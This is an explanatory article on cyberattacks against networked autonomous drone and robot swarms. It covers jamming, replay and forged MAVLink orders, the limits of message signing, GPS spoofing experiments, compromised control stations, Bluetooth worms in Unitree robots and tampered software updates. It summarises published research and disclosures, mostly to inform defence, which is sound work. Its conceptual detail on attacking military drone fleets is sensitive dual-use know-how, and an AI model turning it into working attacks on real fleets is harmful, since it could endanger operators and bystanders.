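# Cyberattack on networked autonomous systems through command links and compromised members

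## What is a networked autonomous force, and what does its network carry?

A networked autonomous force is a group of uncrewed machines that act partly on their own and coordinate by exchanging data. The machines, called members, may be aerial drones, ground robots, boats or a mixture. Armed forces want such groups because one person can direct several machines at once and the group can keep working after losing some of them. An attacker can exploit the same exchange of data, because a false order, a false position or a stolen key on one machine can change what the others do.

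Most writers call such a group a swarm, and they use the word loosely. Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece from a Ukrainian defence outlet, distinguishes a swarm from a large salvo. A hundred drones that take off together and follow pre-programmed routes are a large salvo. If they exchange information, reassign targets after losses and change course as a group, they come much closer to a swarm. The difference matters for security because drones that exchange no messages in flight cannot pass false ones to each other.

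### The parts and their channels

People plan missions and direct members from a control station, which is a computer and its software. The command link carries their orders out and brings reports back by radio, satellite or cable. Members are also linked to one another, often in a mesh network, where each machine relays messages for the rest. This lets the group work without a fixed tower and lets machines drop out and rejoin. The force also receives signals from navigation satellites and software updates from an outside server.

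| Channel | What it carries |
|---|---|
| Command link, outward | Orders: areas to search, routes, permission to attack, recall |
| Command link, back | Position and battery reports, video and other sensor data |
| Links between members | Positions and speeds, status, sensor findings, votes or bids on who does what |
| Satellite navigation | Timing signals from which a receiver works out its own position |
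| Update server | New versions of the software on members and control stations |

The links between members carry the most traffic. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) describes a cycle that each drone repeats throughout the flight. The drone reads its position and velocity from its sensors, sends them to the others, computes the others' distance and relative speed, and then computes its own steering command. That command is the sum of three terms, which steer the drone towards its destination, away from anything too close, and towards the rest of the formation. Each cycle therefore depends on data from neighbours, which the receiving drone uses without verification unless its designers added a check.

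Satellite navigation is a one-way channel that the force does not own. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* that GPS signals are weak and openly broadcast, which leaves them open to spoofing, in which an attacker sends a false signal that the receiver takes for the real one. The update channel is used mostly before take-off. According to The New Times' *Artificial Intelligence Ready to Enter the Fight* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, any compatible drone can join a swarm run by software from the company Auterion after a simple update. This is convenient for the owner, but it also means that one change on the update server can reach many machines.

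### Four ways to coordinate

How much an attacker gains from one captured node depends on how the force divides its work. In *Swarm Robotics*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) distinguish which machines receive the human's orders from how the members then settle the details. They expect real designs to mix methods. Four arrangements cover most designs.

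In the simplest arrangement, one robot acts as central controller. It takes the operator's command and assigns every other member its task, and the members do not coordinate directly. An attacker who takes over an ordinary member gets only that machine and the reports it sends to the controller, while one who takes over the controller gets the whole force. Designers can specify a successor, such as the robot with the lowest tail number or the one flying highest, so that the group can carry on if it loses its controller. This helps when the controller is destroyed, but a controller that an attacker has taken over keeps transmitting, so nothing prompts the others to replace it.

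In a hierarchy, the operator sends commands to several squad leaders, and each leader passes instructions to its own squad. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli judge this structure more robust to broken communications, but slower as the group grows, because orders take longer to reach every member. It also spreads the risk, since an attacker who takes over one squad leader controls only that leader's squad. However, the attacker can also write that squad's reports, which the operator relies on to know what is happening in that part of the field.

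Members that coordinate by agreement don't need a commanding node. They run a consensus procedure, exchanging messages until they reach a common value such as a heading or a meeting point, or they assign tasks by vote or auction. In an auction, each member might report its distance from the target, its remaining battery and its payload, and the best-placed one gets the task. A compromised member is only one participant, but the others act on what it reports. It can win a task by falsely reporting the shortest distance and a full battery, then leave the task undone while the others treat the target as covered. These procedures can tolerate only a limited number of compromised members, and the limit depends partly on which members are connected to each other.

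In the last arrangement, members follow simple local rules. Each reacts to what its neighbours are doing, like a starling in a flock, without a shared plan or a vote. Such a group can even work without explicit messages if members observe one another with their own sensors. However, designers find the behaviour of the whole group very hard to predict, even when they know exactly how each unit works.

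An attacker who displaces one member of such a group also displaces its neighbours. Yao and colleagues demonstrated this in a simulated delivery flight of five drones by giving one drone a false satellite position. When it drifted aside, its neighbour steered after it to keep the formation. This pull outweighed the neighbour's push away from an obstacle, and the neighbour hit it. The drone with the false position was not in the collision, so an investigator would have little reason to suspect it. The more general of their two search tools found weaknesses of this kind at average rates of 60.2% and 86.5% under the two control algorithms they tested. These rates assume an attacker who already knows the route, the obstacle and the algorithm. The simulations establish the mechanism but are much weaker evidence of how often it would work outdoors.

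### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers classify the harm an attacker can do by which of three properties it breaks. Confidentiality, one of the three, means that only the intended recipients can read the data. Someone who can read a drone group's position reports knows where it is heading. *Towards Reliable Service Provisioning for Dynamic UAV Clusters in Low-Altitude Economy Networks* (2025) treats the theft of a session key, the temporary secret members use to encrypt their messages, as an attack on confidentiality. An enemy can still detect encrypted transmissions without being able to read them. European Security & Defence, a trade magazine, notes that a swarm's radio traffic can give a listening enemy the first warning that the swarm is near.

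Integrity means that data is correct and comes from where it appears to come from. An order loses integrity if someone alters it in transit, so that "hold position" arrives as "return to base". A drone's position data loses integrity if its receiver follows a spoofed satellite signal.

Availability means that the data and the machines are there when people need them. Jamming attacks availability by covering a signal with noise so that nobody can receive it. Yao and colleagues cite a drone show in Hong Kong at which 46 drones crashed because of GPS jamming. Availability can also fail without any enemy. *Ukrainian forces using drone swarms that autonomously locate and strike targets* (Cherevko, 2025), a summary of a Wall Street Journal report, says that drones running software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer at one stage exchanged so much information that they overloaded their own network.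 The properties can also conflict, because a member that discards every doubtful message protects its integrity but may miss a genuine order to stop.

### Outsiders, insiders and three kinds of failed member

An outsider attacks the link without holding any of the force's keys. *Towards Reliable Service Provisioning* uses the standard model of this attacker, the Dolev-Yao model, which assumes the attacker fully controls the channel and can intercept, change and invent messages. Cryptography handles much of this threat because members check each message and drop any that was forged without the right key. The paper excludes denial of service, which is a large omission for wartime radio links because cryptography can't prevent jamming.

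An insider is an attacker who controls the software, keys or data of a member that the other members still accept. This compromised member's messages pass the check because its keys are genuine. Wang and colleagues observe that existing schemes mainly verify a drone's identity once, when it joins the network, but an enemy may capture or compromise it later. The attacker can then falsify sensor data or disrupt the group's coordination, and can also make the drone behave correctly for a while to avoid suspicion.

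Satellite spoofing falls between these two threats. In the simulation by Yao and colleagues, the attacker was an outsider who could not read or alter the drones' messages, but the affected drone still sent its neighbours a genuine message containing a wrong position. Authentication verifies who sent a message but not whether its contents are true.

Theorists also grade members by how badly they can fail. A crashed member stops and sends nothing more, so the others only have to notice its silence. A malicious member, in the vocabulary of consensus theory, sends all its neighbours the same false thing. A Byzantine member may behave in any way, and may send different neighbours different things. (The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on a plan by messenger.)

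Suppose a group is agreeing on a heading and its uncompromised members favour north. A malicious member that reports east to everyone may pull the whole group off course, but every member receives the same false report. A Byzantine member can split the group by reporting east to one neighbour and west to another. It cannot do this if every neighbour receives the same broadcast, but it can if it has a separate link to each.

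### What is in use

The best-documented groups of drones that coordinate in combat are Ukrainian, and they are small. Cherevko describes a typical Swarmer mission in September 2025 as involving three drones; other units had launched up to eight together, and tests had reached 25. The operator sets the area to search and orders the attack once the drones have located a target. One drone scouts and plots the route, and software on the drones then sets when each of the others releases its bombs. *Drone Swarms Go to War*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the operator can abort the mission but can transmit to the group only once a minute, a limit meant to reduce exposure to enemy interference. An abort order may therefore take up to a minute to reach the drones.

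It is less clear how widespread this has become. Fink and Westlake, who develop Swarmer's systems, write in *NATO Drones* (2026) that its software has supported more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. That is a vendor's count, and it does not separate coordinated groups from single drones. In *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, written for the defence publisher Janes, Rozouvan quotes Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's chief of electronic and cyber warfare, who said in July 2026 that swarming software exists but is "not combat proven yet". The two statements conflict less than they seem to, because Pavlenko defined swarming as a coordinated strike without operator involvement, and in Swarmer's missions an operator orders the attack.

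Other Ukrainian teams leave more of the coordination to the control station. The Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes cargo drones in use at the front in November 2026. The operator marks an area on a map, and software calculates routes for the whole group. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. The operator takes manual control only in the final minutes. The ministry says one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month. Spoofed satellite signals can't mislead drones that fly without GPS, but the ministry credits secure communications with keeping them on course, so the drones now depend more on those communications. Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers* reports a similar division of labour in Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian bomber-drone unit, where one pilot handles up to five aircraft and connects for a few minutes to line up each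 strike.

People kept even closer control in the US Navy's best-known recent trial. On or about 28 September 2025, the warship Cooperstown launched four aerial drones and one uncrewed boat against the retired frigate Simpson in the Atlantic. They made three strikes as part of a wider live-fire attack that sank the frigate, according to Defense One's *The Navy used drones to sink a retired warship* (2026). Officers commanded the exercise mainly from an operations centre ashore, where a robotics coordinator monitored each machine, and the account does not show the machines dividing tasks among themselves. It therefore does not fully support the description of the group as an autonomous swarm in Small Wars Journal's *Drone Swarm vs. US Navy Frigate* (2026). The commander also paused most of the aerial drone flights for a few days while engineers looked into suspected interference with communications.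 Defense One does not mention a hostile cause.

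## How can an attacker interfere through the command link?

An attacker outside the force has five main ways to interfere with it by radio: jamming signals, listening to them, replaying recorded messages, sending false orders and spoofing satellite navigation. Jamming needs only a transmitter on the right frequency. The attacks later in this list need more, such as knowledge of the message format, precisely timed signals or a stolen key. An attacker who spoofs satellite navigation can move a member without sending any order.

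### Jamming

Jamming, the attack on availability, succeeds if the noise at the receiver is strong enough relative to the signal. This often depends on distance, because a radio signal in open air weakens with the square of the distance it travels. If a drone is ten kilometres from its control station and one kilometre from a jammer of equal power, the jamming reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the orders do. The jamming is much weaker at the station, which may still receive the drone's reports.

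The links between members are harder to block because members usually travel close together. If two drones fly 100 metres apart and transmit at the same power as a jammer one kilometre away, each receives the other's signal a hundred times more strongly than the jammer's noise. Jamming can therefore cut a group off from its operator while its members continue to coordinate.

A member that loses its command link switches to a lost-link behaviour programmed before the mission. Common choices are to hover, land, fly home or carry on. An enemy can pick up a drone that lands, a drone that flies home abandons its task, and the operator can't recall one that carries on.

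An attacker can also cut some links without jamming them. Wi-Fi devices use short management messages to end a connection, and many networks accept forged ones. In *Defending Against Consumer Drone Privacy Attacks*, Watkins lists tests on three consumer drones, made by DJI, Parrot and 3DR, in which forged messages disconnected the phone or the controller every time. Watkins later did the same to a DJI drone that was following a target by itself, and the drone dropped out of its autonomous mode, which still depended on a connection to the operator.

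### Listening and replaying

Eavesdropping breaks confidentiality but doesn't change the member's behavior, so nobody in the force has a reason to notice. The attacker needs a receiver within range and, if the force encrypts its traffic, the key.

Many small drones have had poorly protected command links. They communicate through MAVLink, an open message protocol. *Zero Trust for Multi-RAT IoT* (2026) notes that MAVLink's first version sends everything unencrypted. The telemetry radios that often carry MAVLink can encrypt the link, but every radio in the network then uses the same unchanging key. An attacker who extracts that key from one radio can read the whole network's traffic, including anything recorded earlier.

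In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine message and retransmits it later, without needing to decrypt it. If the control station ordered a drone back to base at noon, the same transmission might send it back again at three. This violates integrity even though the message is unaltered, because the operator did not give that order at three. Encryption alone doesn't prevent the attack, since the repeated message decrypts correctly.

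The usual defence against replayed messages is to put a counter or timestamp inside the protected part of each message and reject anything old. Rebolo, Grilo and Ribeiro (2025), in *Secure Command, Control and Communications Systems (C3) for Army UxVs*, describe a prototype command system whose receivers discard messages outside a 400-millisecond window. On the tactical radio they tested, a message and its reply took between 839 and 968 milliseconds, so an order travelling one way takes about as long as the window allows. A narrow window gives an attacker little time to replay a message, but on a slow radio it may also cause receivers to reject genuine orders.

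### False orders and the MAVLink protocol

Injecting a false order attacks integrity directly, and the member carries the order out. The MAVLink protocol is a useful example because its specification is public and the two main open-source autopilots (the software that flies the machine), PX4 and ArduPilot, both use it. *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) explains that users set a drone's mission, flight parameters, home position and geofence (the boundary it must not cross) through MAVLink messages. A false message can therefore do harm well after it arrives. For example, a drone with a changed home position flies normally until something makes it return home, and then it flies to the wrong place.

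MAVLink's *Packet Serialization* sets out what each message contains:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Start marker | A fixed value that shows where a message begins and which version it uses |
| Length | The size of the payload |
| Flags (version 2 only) | Format features, including whether the message has a signature |
| Sequence number | A running count from 0 to 255, used to notice lost messages |
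| Sender | One number for the machine and one for the component, such as its autopilot or camera |
| Message type | Which order or report this is |
| Payload | The content, up to 255 bytes |
| Checksum | Two bytes calculated from the rest of the message |
| Signature (version 2 only, optional) | Thirteen bytes that prove the sender holds the key |

The checksum is meant to catch transmission errors. The receiver recalculates it and drops the message if the results differ. However, the formula is public and uses no secret, so a forger can calculate a correct checksum as easily as the control station can. The sender's number does not prove who sent the message either, because whoever writes the message fills it in. Version 1 has no other check, so a receiver cannot tell who sent an order and acts on any that is complete and well formed.

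*Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) concludes that an attacker within radio range could redirect an ArduPilot drone this way and send normal-looking status messages to hide the takeover. The paper analyzes the design and leaves simulations for later work. Practical evidence comes from the consumer drones that Watkins lists. Injected MAVLink commands overrode the controller on the Parrot and 3DR drones, but the DJI drone was not vulnerable. Those models are now old, and three drones provide little evidence of how common the weakness is today.

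#### How signing works

Version 2 of the protocol added optional signatures. Under the scheme in MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the control station and the drone hold the same secret key, 32 bytes long. The sender attaches 13 bytes to each message. One byte identifies the radio link, six hold a timestamp in units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015, and six hold the signature itself:

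signature = first 48 bits of SHA-256(key + header + payload + checksum + link number + timestamp)

The plus signs mean that the sender joins the pieces end to end. SHA-256 is a hash function that turns any input into 256 bits and gives an unrelated result if even one bit of the input changes. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. A receiver that holds the key repeats the calculation and compares the results.

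The timestamp is part of the hashed data, so an attacker can't put a new time on a recorded message without invalidating the signature. The receiver discards a message if its timestamp is older than that of the last message in the same stream, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock.

Cutting the hash to 48 bits keeps messages short and still leaves about 281 trillion possible signatures. A telemetry radio running at 250 kilobits per second can carry at most about 1,250 of the shortest signed messages each second. At that rate, an attacker would need roughly 7,000 years to try every possible signature for one message, so guessing signatures is not a realistic attack.

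#### What signing leaves open

The most basic problem is that message signing may be off. PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* lists "disabled" as the default, and even after someone turns signing on, the autopilot accepts every message until it has a key. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-1579 Detail*, published in March 2026, says that without signing, anyone who can reach a PX4 drone's MAVLink interface can send any message, including one that gives interactive access to the drone's computer. The US government's industrial control security team rated the weakness's severity 9.3 out of 10.

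PX4's developers provide message signing but don't require it. Their *MAVLink Security Hardening for Production Deployments* makes the companies that build drones around the autopilot responsible for choosing secure radios and turning signing on. Two drones with the same autopilot can therefore respond completely differently to a forged command. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* describes signing as "often disabled" but gives no count.

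Signing also leaves messages readable to eavesdroppers on both autopilots, as ArduPilot's *MAVLink2 Signing* notes for its own version. PX4 always accepts three kinds of unsigned message (radio status, reports of nearby aircraft and collision warnings) because some of the equipment that sends them can't sign.

Protection against replay depends on the drone's clock being roughly correct. PX4 saves its latest timestamp during an orderly shutdown, but most operators switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so the saved timestamp usually dates from when the key was loaded. Until the restarted drone gets the correct time from satellite navigation or a newer signed message, it is less able to reject old messages.

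The hardest limitation to remove is that the same shared key creates and checks signatures, so any machine that can verify an order can also forge one. PX4 keeps the key in a file on the drone's memory card, and anyone who has the card can read it. The standard C and Python libraries for MAVLink support one key per link, although MAVLink allows other software to manage a separate key for each connection. If an operator gives a whole fleet the same key for convenience, losing one drone exposes all of them.

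### Spoofing satellite navigation

From the arrival time of each satellite's signal, a receiver measures an apparent distance:

apparent distance = true distance + receiver's clock error × speed of light

A satellite navigation receiver needs signals from at least four satellites to calculate the three coordinates of its position and its own clock error. It also corrects for errors in the satellites' clocks and for delays in the atmosphere. A spoofer transmits imitation signals whose timing fits some other place, and the receiver calculates that place instead. Galan-Figueras, Fernandez-Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *First Galileo SAS Authenticated Time Solution*, attribute this weakness to the predictability of older civilian signals, since an attacker can know in advance both the data they carry and the code receivers use to measure distance.

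An attacker who compromises the integrity of a member's position data makes the member correct an error that doesn't exist. If a hovering drone's receiver wrongly indicates that the drone has drifted east, the autopilot steers west. The attacker doesn't need to use the command link, and the operator's screen shows the false position too.

#### The Texas experiments

*Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012) describes the first well-documented demonstration of GPS spoofing on a drone. The University of Texas team carried it out in June 2012 at White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico, at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security. The target was an unmodified Hornet Mini, a helicopter drone about five feet long, of a kind that police forces used. Its navigation software combined satellite positions with readings from an altimeter, a magnetometer and motion sensors.

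The drone hovered about 60 feet above the ground, 620 metres from the team's transmitter. The transmitter imitated the genuine signals so closely that the receiver switched to the false ones without interruption. The team then introduced a false drift, and the drone flew the opposite way to cancel it. In the last three demonstrations, they made the receiver report that the drone was climbing, which caused the drone to descend sharply.

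The Hornet Mini descended even though it ignored satellite readings of height and relied on its altimeter. It used the satellite reading of vertical speed to predict its height between altimeter readings, so the false speed still affected its height estimate. An independent sensor protects a quantity such as height only if the navigation software doesn't also estimate it from the spoofed source.

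Shepard and colleagues achieved control in three dimensions, but only for short periods, and a safety pilot stood by to stop the drone from drifting out of control. Once the receiver is reporting false positions, the autopilot can no longer hold the drone steady, so the attacker must steady it instead. To do that, the attacker has to know the drone's true position to within metres at every moment and predict how its autopilot will react. Shepard and colleagues concluded that causing a crash is fairly easy but steering precisely is difficult. Kerns, Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys published a journal article in 2014 on how a spoofer could control a drone in motion.

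Ten years after White Sands, Sathaye, Strohmeier and colleagues found similar results when they tested popular DJI and Autel drones inside a closed chamber (*An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs*, 2022). The drones were still vulnerable to false GPS signals, but a complete takeover required someone to adjust those signals carefully in real time.

#### Spoofing a whole group

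A group should be better able than a single system to detect a false position signal. If one transmitter broadcasts a single false position, every receiver in range reports roughly the same place. Members can detect the contradiction by comparing positions if they have other data showing that they are spread out.

*GNSS-WASP* (Tibaldo, Sathaye and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that gets around this check. It uses at least four synchronised transmitters, each placed in line with the satellite it imitates. Receivers in different places then pick up the false signals at slightly different times, as they would with real satellites. The whole group appears to be somewhere else, with its formation intact, and the attacker doesn't need to know where each member is. The false positions also follow the members' real movements, so comparing them with motion sensor readings reveals little.

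The team built a prototype and tested it on commercial receivers. With two receivers about ten metres apart, the false positions kept the spacing correct to within 0.97 metres on average, at locations a kilometre from the point where the attack was most accurate. In simulation, a square formation of four receivers within one square kilometre did not detect the attack. The work shows that comparing distances is not a sufficient defence, but it doesn't show that anyone can already divert a large drone group outdoors, because the hardware test used only two receivers and the larger results are simulated. Widely spaced receivers that collect errors over a longer period can still detect the attack, but this requires extra equipment and gives a slower warning.

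#### What receivers can do now

Galileo, the European Union's satellite system, has authenticated its civilian navigation data since July 2025. Galileo adds a tag to each transmission, computed with a secret key that it releases only afterwards. The receiver stores the data, waits for the key and then checks the tag. To forge a valid tag, an attacker would need the key before its release.

Galileo's authentication service, OSNMA, protects the orbit and clock data that satellites broadcast, but a receiver's position also depends on when the signals arrive. An attacker can record genuine signals and delay some of them to change the calculated position without altering the data. Tibaldo and colleagues cite an earlier team that got past OSNMA this way. The European GNSS Service Centre acknowledges in *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) that the service neither prevents spoofing nor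 protects against jamming. New trucks and buses in the EU must carry equipment that uses OSNMA, but the article mentions drone navigation only as an emerging possibility.

A second Galileo service, still in testing, is meant to close the gap by encrypting the code that receivers use to measure distance. In 2026, Galan-Figueras and colleagues used it to obtain what they believe is the first authenticated time from a civilian satellite signal. They could not obtain a position because only two satellites offered the service and at most one was in view at a time. The checks also arrive at least ten seconds after the signal and are 30 seconds apart, so a drone flying at 20 metres per second covers 600 metres between checks.

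A receiver with several antennas can act sooner. It estimates where each signal comes from and suppresses those from suspicious directions, which works well against a single transmitter on the ground. It needs more hardware, and Galan-Figueras and colleagues caution that it can't always tell a subtle spoofer from real satellites. Encrypted military signals are far harder to imitate, but a drone loses that protection if jamming makes it fall back on civilian ones. Some experts suggested this might explain Iran's capture of a US drone in 2011, but Shepard and colleagues considered Iran's account highly questionable.

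### What stronger links cost

Encrypting a command link adds little overhead. Rebolo and colleagues review earlier tests in which a modern cipher, ChaCha20, left MAVLink's message rate almost unchanged. Managing the keys is harder, because someone has to distribute them before the mission, replace them during it and cancel any that an enemy captures.

Their own prototype shows what careful key management involves. Every machine has its own certificate, which proves its identity, and a separate credential, signed by the commander, that lists what the machine may do on a particular link and when that permission expires. If the enemy captures a control station, the commander broadcasts a list of cancelled certificates, and each machine that receives the list passes it on and ends its connections to the captured station. An encrypted radio can't do this alone because, as the team points out,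 it will go on transmitting orders from a captured station.

An attacker who jams the network can delay the cancellation, and the captured station keeps its authority in the meantime. Expiry dates limit the damage, but a machine in this system accepts a credential only if it also holds an unexpired cancellation list. Prolonged jamming could therefore leave genuine control stations unable to open new connections.

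Radios that resist jamming usually carry less data. A frequency-hopping radio changes channel many times a second, in an order that sender and receiver derive from a shared secret. A jammer that can't predict the order has to spread its power across the channels, so if there are 64, each gets one sixty-fourth of it. The radios must stay synchronised and need a wide enough band, and a jammer that is powerful or close enough can still jam the whole band. The protected military radio that Rebolo and colleagues tested carried 3.8 to 5 kilobits per second, too little for useful video, while Wi-Fi carried more than 25 megabits per second. Setting up a secure connection took about 16 seconds by radio and 0.3 seconds by Wi-Fi, a difference the team attributed to the radio rather than the cryptography. They recommend protected radios for links between commanders and control stations and faster radios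 for steering the vehicles, so the vehicles would still depend on links that are easier to jam.

A directional antenna concentrates its signal towards the intended receiver and picks up less from other directions. This weakens jamming from the side and makes eavesdropping harder. But the antenna adds weight and has to stay pointed at its partner while both may be moving. This is more difficult in a group, where each neighbour lies in a different direction. The antenna also gives little protection against a jammer in line with the control station.

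Fibre-optic cable removes the radio link. The drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, and orders and video travel through the cable as light. A jammer can't affect it, and an eavesdropper would need physical access to the cable. But the spool's weight reduces the payload the drone can carry, and the drone can go no farther than the cable's length and loses contact if the cable snags or breaks. Each cable connects one drone to its operator, so members that need to exchange data must go through the control station or return to radio. Several cables in the same airspace can also tangle.

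A drone can navigate without satellites by comparing camera images with a stored map or measuring how the ground moves beneath it, so spoofed satellite signals can't mislead it. Darkness, fog, water and featureless ground make this unreliable, and small errors in measured movement add up over a long flight. Cameras are also open to interference. When Watkins attacked a DJI drone's optical sensors, the flight record showed an abrupt change in control. Camera navigation also doesn't restore a jammed command link, so the drone may be able to track its position but not receive an order to stop.

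### Valid keys in an attacker's hands

Strengthening the command link doesn't stop a compromised member, because the member has genuine keys, its radio follows the correct hopping sequence, and its fibre-optic cable carries any false reports it sends.

What the attacker can do depends on how the force has distributed its keys. If all members share one MAVLink key, whoever controls one drone can sign orders in the control station's name, and the others can't cryptographically distinguish them from real ones. If each member has its own key and a restricted set of permissions, as in the system Rebolo and colleagues built, the attacker can't give orders as the commander. The compromised member can still send whatever it has permission to send, such as a false position or a false report that an area is empty. The commander can cancel the member's certificate, but only after someone discovers the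 compromise.

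## How can a break-in spread from one machine to the fleet?

If the software that reads a compromised member's messages has a flaw, an attacker can use a message to take control of the receiving computer. The attacker can spread this way directly from one member to another, or through the control station to the rest of the fleet. An attacker who breaks into an update server can also reach every machine that installs software from it.

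### Through the control station

The control station's software reads data from every member throughout the mission. Much of this data is numbers, such as positions and battery levels, but members also send text, such as warnings, and files, such as flight logs. To handle the data safely, the software must check that each item has the expected form and length. Programmers may skip these checks because the members and the station belong to the same operator.

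Most drone security research attacks the vehicle, but Aleks (2026), a researcher at the security company ASEC, started from an infected drone and attacked the control station. The audit covered six projects for controlling MAVLink drones. Mission Planner and QGroundControl are control-station programs with maps and menus, while operators run MAVProxy by typing commands. MAVSDK and DroneKit are code libraries for building control software, and MAVROS connects MAVLink machines to ROS, a widely used robotics framework.

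All six trusted what the vehicle sent, a fault Aleks calls a broken trust boundary. The audit produced 14 findings that stem from this fault, including two chains of flaws that let a compromised drone run the attacker's code on the operator's computer. Aleks announced these results in the abstract of a talk for PX4's developer summit in October 2026. The abstract doesn't identify the projects that the two chains affect or give the maintainers' response, so operators can't tell from it whether an up-to-date station is safe.

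An attacker who controls the station needs no further flaw to reach the other members, because the station holds the keys that sign orders and the members carry out signed orders. The attacker can divert the members or use the station's maintenance functions to change their settings and software. If the attacker only sent orders, the operator can recover by replacing the station and its keys, but if the attacker changed the members' software, someone has to reload it on every machine.

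Aleks's abstract describes the spread from the station down to other drones as a consequence of controlling the station, but doesn't report a test on a second drone. *Hacking a drone to attack the hive or control station* (Laskov, 2026) attributes the danger to the trust and connections that already exist between the drones and the station. Message signing doesn't remove that trust, because a compromised member signs with a genuine key.

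An attacker may not have to break into the control station if a drone holds the same key. At the DEF CON hacking conference in 2026, one competition exercise gave contestants a copy of an ArduPilot drone's stored settings. In *AEROSPACE VILLAGE STARPWN CTF Defcon 34*, kore (2026) found that the copy contained the complete key for signing MAVLink messages, which let anyone holding it pose as the control station. The organisers built the exercise as a puzzle, so it isn't evidence of an attack on a working fleet. In a real fleet, the recovered key would work on the other drones only if they shared it.

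Aleks notes that a handful of operators may now supervise dozens or hundreds of drones, which makes each station more valuable to an attacker. A force can divide its drones among several stations so that losing one station exposes only part of the group. Dividing them helps less if all the stations run the same program, because an attack that exploits a flaw in one will work on the others.

### From member to member

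Members can also infect one another without involving the station. The attacker needs a connection between two members and a flaw in the software that receives the messages. If the newly compromised member can then repeat the attack on its own, the result is a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. Attacks may also spread between robots directed by language models through the text of their messages.

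NIST's *CVE-2026-32709* records a flaw in the PX4 autopilot that let any machine on the same MAVLink network read, change or delete files on a drone's flight controller, because the software didn't confine requests to the intended folder. A worm could have used the flaw to alter another drone's files, but to keep spreading it would also have had to make that drone run the attack. PX4's developers fixed the flaw in a preliminary version of release 1.17.

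Other recent PX4 findings concern a single vehicle. Nefeli Georgilas, a master's student at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, presented several at DEF CON in 2026. Some involve memory corruption, in which bad input overwrites part of a program's memory. Another fault, in the part of PX4 that sends flight logs over MAVLink, disrupts the running count of messages, prevents the operator from sending vital commands and makes the drone's reports unreliable. OSV's *CVE-2026-32743* records a log-handling flaw, since fixed, that crashed the software handling the link, with a similar effect.

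These logging faults let an attacker disable a drone but not use it to break into others. They still matter to a fleet because the attacker can repeat the attack on every drone that runs the same software version. Designers can limit the damage by isolating the link software from the rest of the drone's computer.

#### The Unitree flaws

Evidence about spread between robots is better for Unitree, a Chinese company that makes robot dogs and humanoids. In September 2025, *Unitree Robot BLE Service Command Injection Analysis* (Makris and Finisterre, 2025) disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth connection that owners use to set up a robot's Wi-Fi. Every robot used the same built-in encryption key and accepted the same trivial proof of identity. The software also passed the network details to the operating system without checking them, so an attacker could hide commands in them and take complete control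 of the robot.

IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that the flaw affected the Go2 and B2 robot dogs and the G1 and H1 humanoids. Makris and Finisterre called it "wormable", meaning that an infected robot could search for others in Bluetooth range and infect them without human help. They inferred this. Their working attack ran from a computer program and an Android app, and they report no test in which one robot infected another.

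It is reasonable to infer that an infected robot could infect its neighbours, because it has a Bluetooth radio and can run the attacker's programs, and its neighbours accept the same key. This does not establish how reliably the infection would pass between moving robots or how far it would spread in a real workplace, where Bluetooth might reach only tens of metres.

Makris found the flaw in April 2025, and the researchers began contacting Unitree in May. They say the company replied in July that fixes for the G1's known weaknesses could take "quarters or years". Owners of every affected model therefore depended on one company's repair schedule. Most of these robots are civilian, although Makris and Finisterre cite a trial of the robots by British police and their use by China's army.

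A separate attack on the G1 in 2026 came closer to demonstrating a worm. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), the security researcher Olivier Laflamme tested spread between two G1 robots in one room. The test shows that an infection can pass from one robot to another, but it provides little evidence of how fast one would spread through forty robots.

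Laflamme's attack required key material specific to the target robot. Unitree's cloud service supplied it to anyone with a valid account, without checking whether they owned the robot. Unitree added that check in July 2026, which blocked the demonstrated route without changing the robots. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) adds that new robot software released on 1 September reportedly also blocks the attack, though Laflamme hasn't verified this.

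A worm could use many of the robot flaws that researchers report. Worms spread most easily through flaws that work over a network, without a login or any action by the user. Modern Robotics & A.I. cites a new public database in which 167 of 255 robot-specific flaws (65.5%) fit that description. Only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix. These figures cover disclosed flaws, so they don't show what share of robots in use is vulnerable.

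### From a shared server

An attacker who controls the update server may not need a flaw in the members, because software updates are meant to change how a machine works. Well-designed machines check that each update carries the manufacturer's digital signature, which lets them reject any that were altered on the way. This check doesn't help if the attacker has stolen the signing key or inserted harmful code before the manufacturer signed the update.

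Attackers have already tried to spread malware through software updates. *Hackers slipped malware into a German drone maker's software update* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an attempt against Quantum Systems. A parts supplier can expose more fleets than a drone maker can, because several makers may build on its products. In July 2026, hackers took over the infrastructure of CubePilot, which makes autopilot hardware, according to *Дронам едва не промыли мозги. Хакеры захватили инфраструктуру CubePilot* (Antipov, 2026).

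An update reaches members only when they connect to the server and install it, which for most drones happens before take-off. So an operator can update a few machines first and watch them before updating the rest. This precaution fails if the harmful code stays inactive until a chosen date, and it also delays genuine security fixes for the remaining machines.

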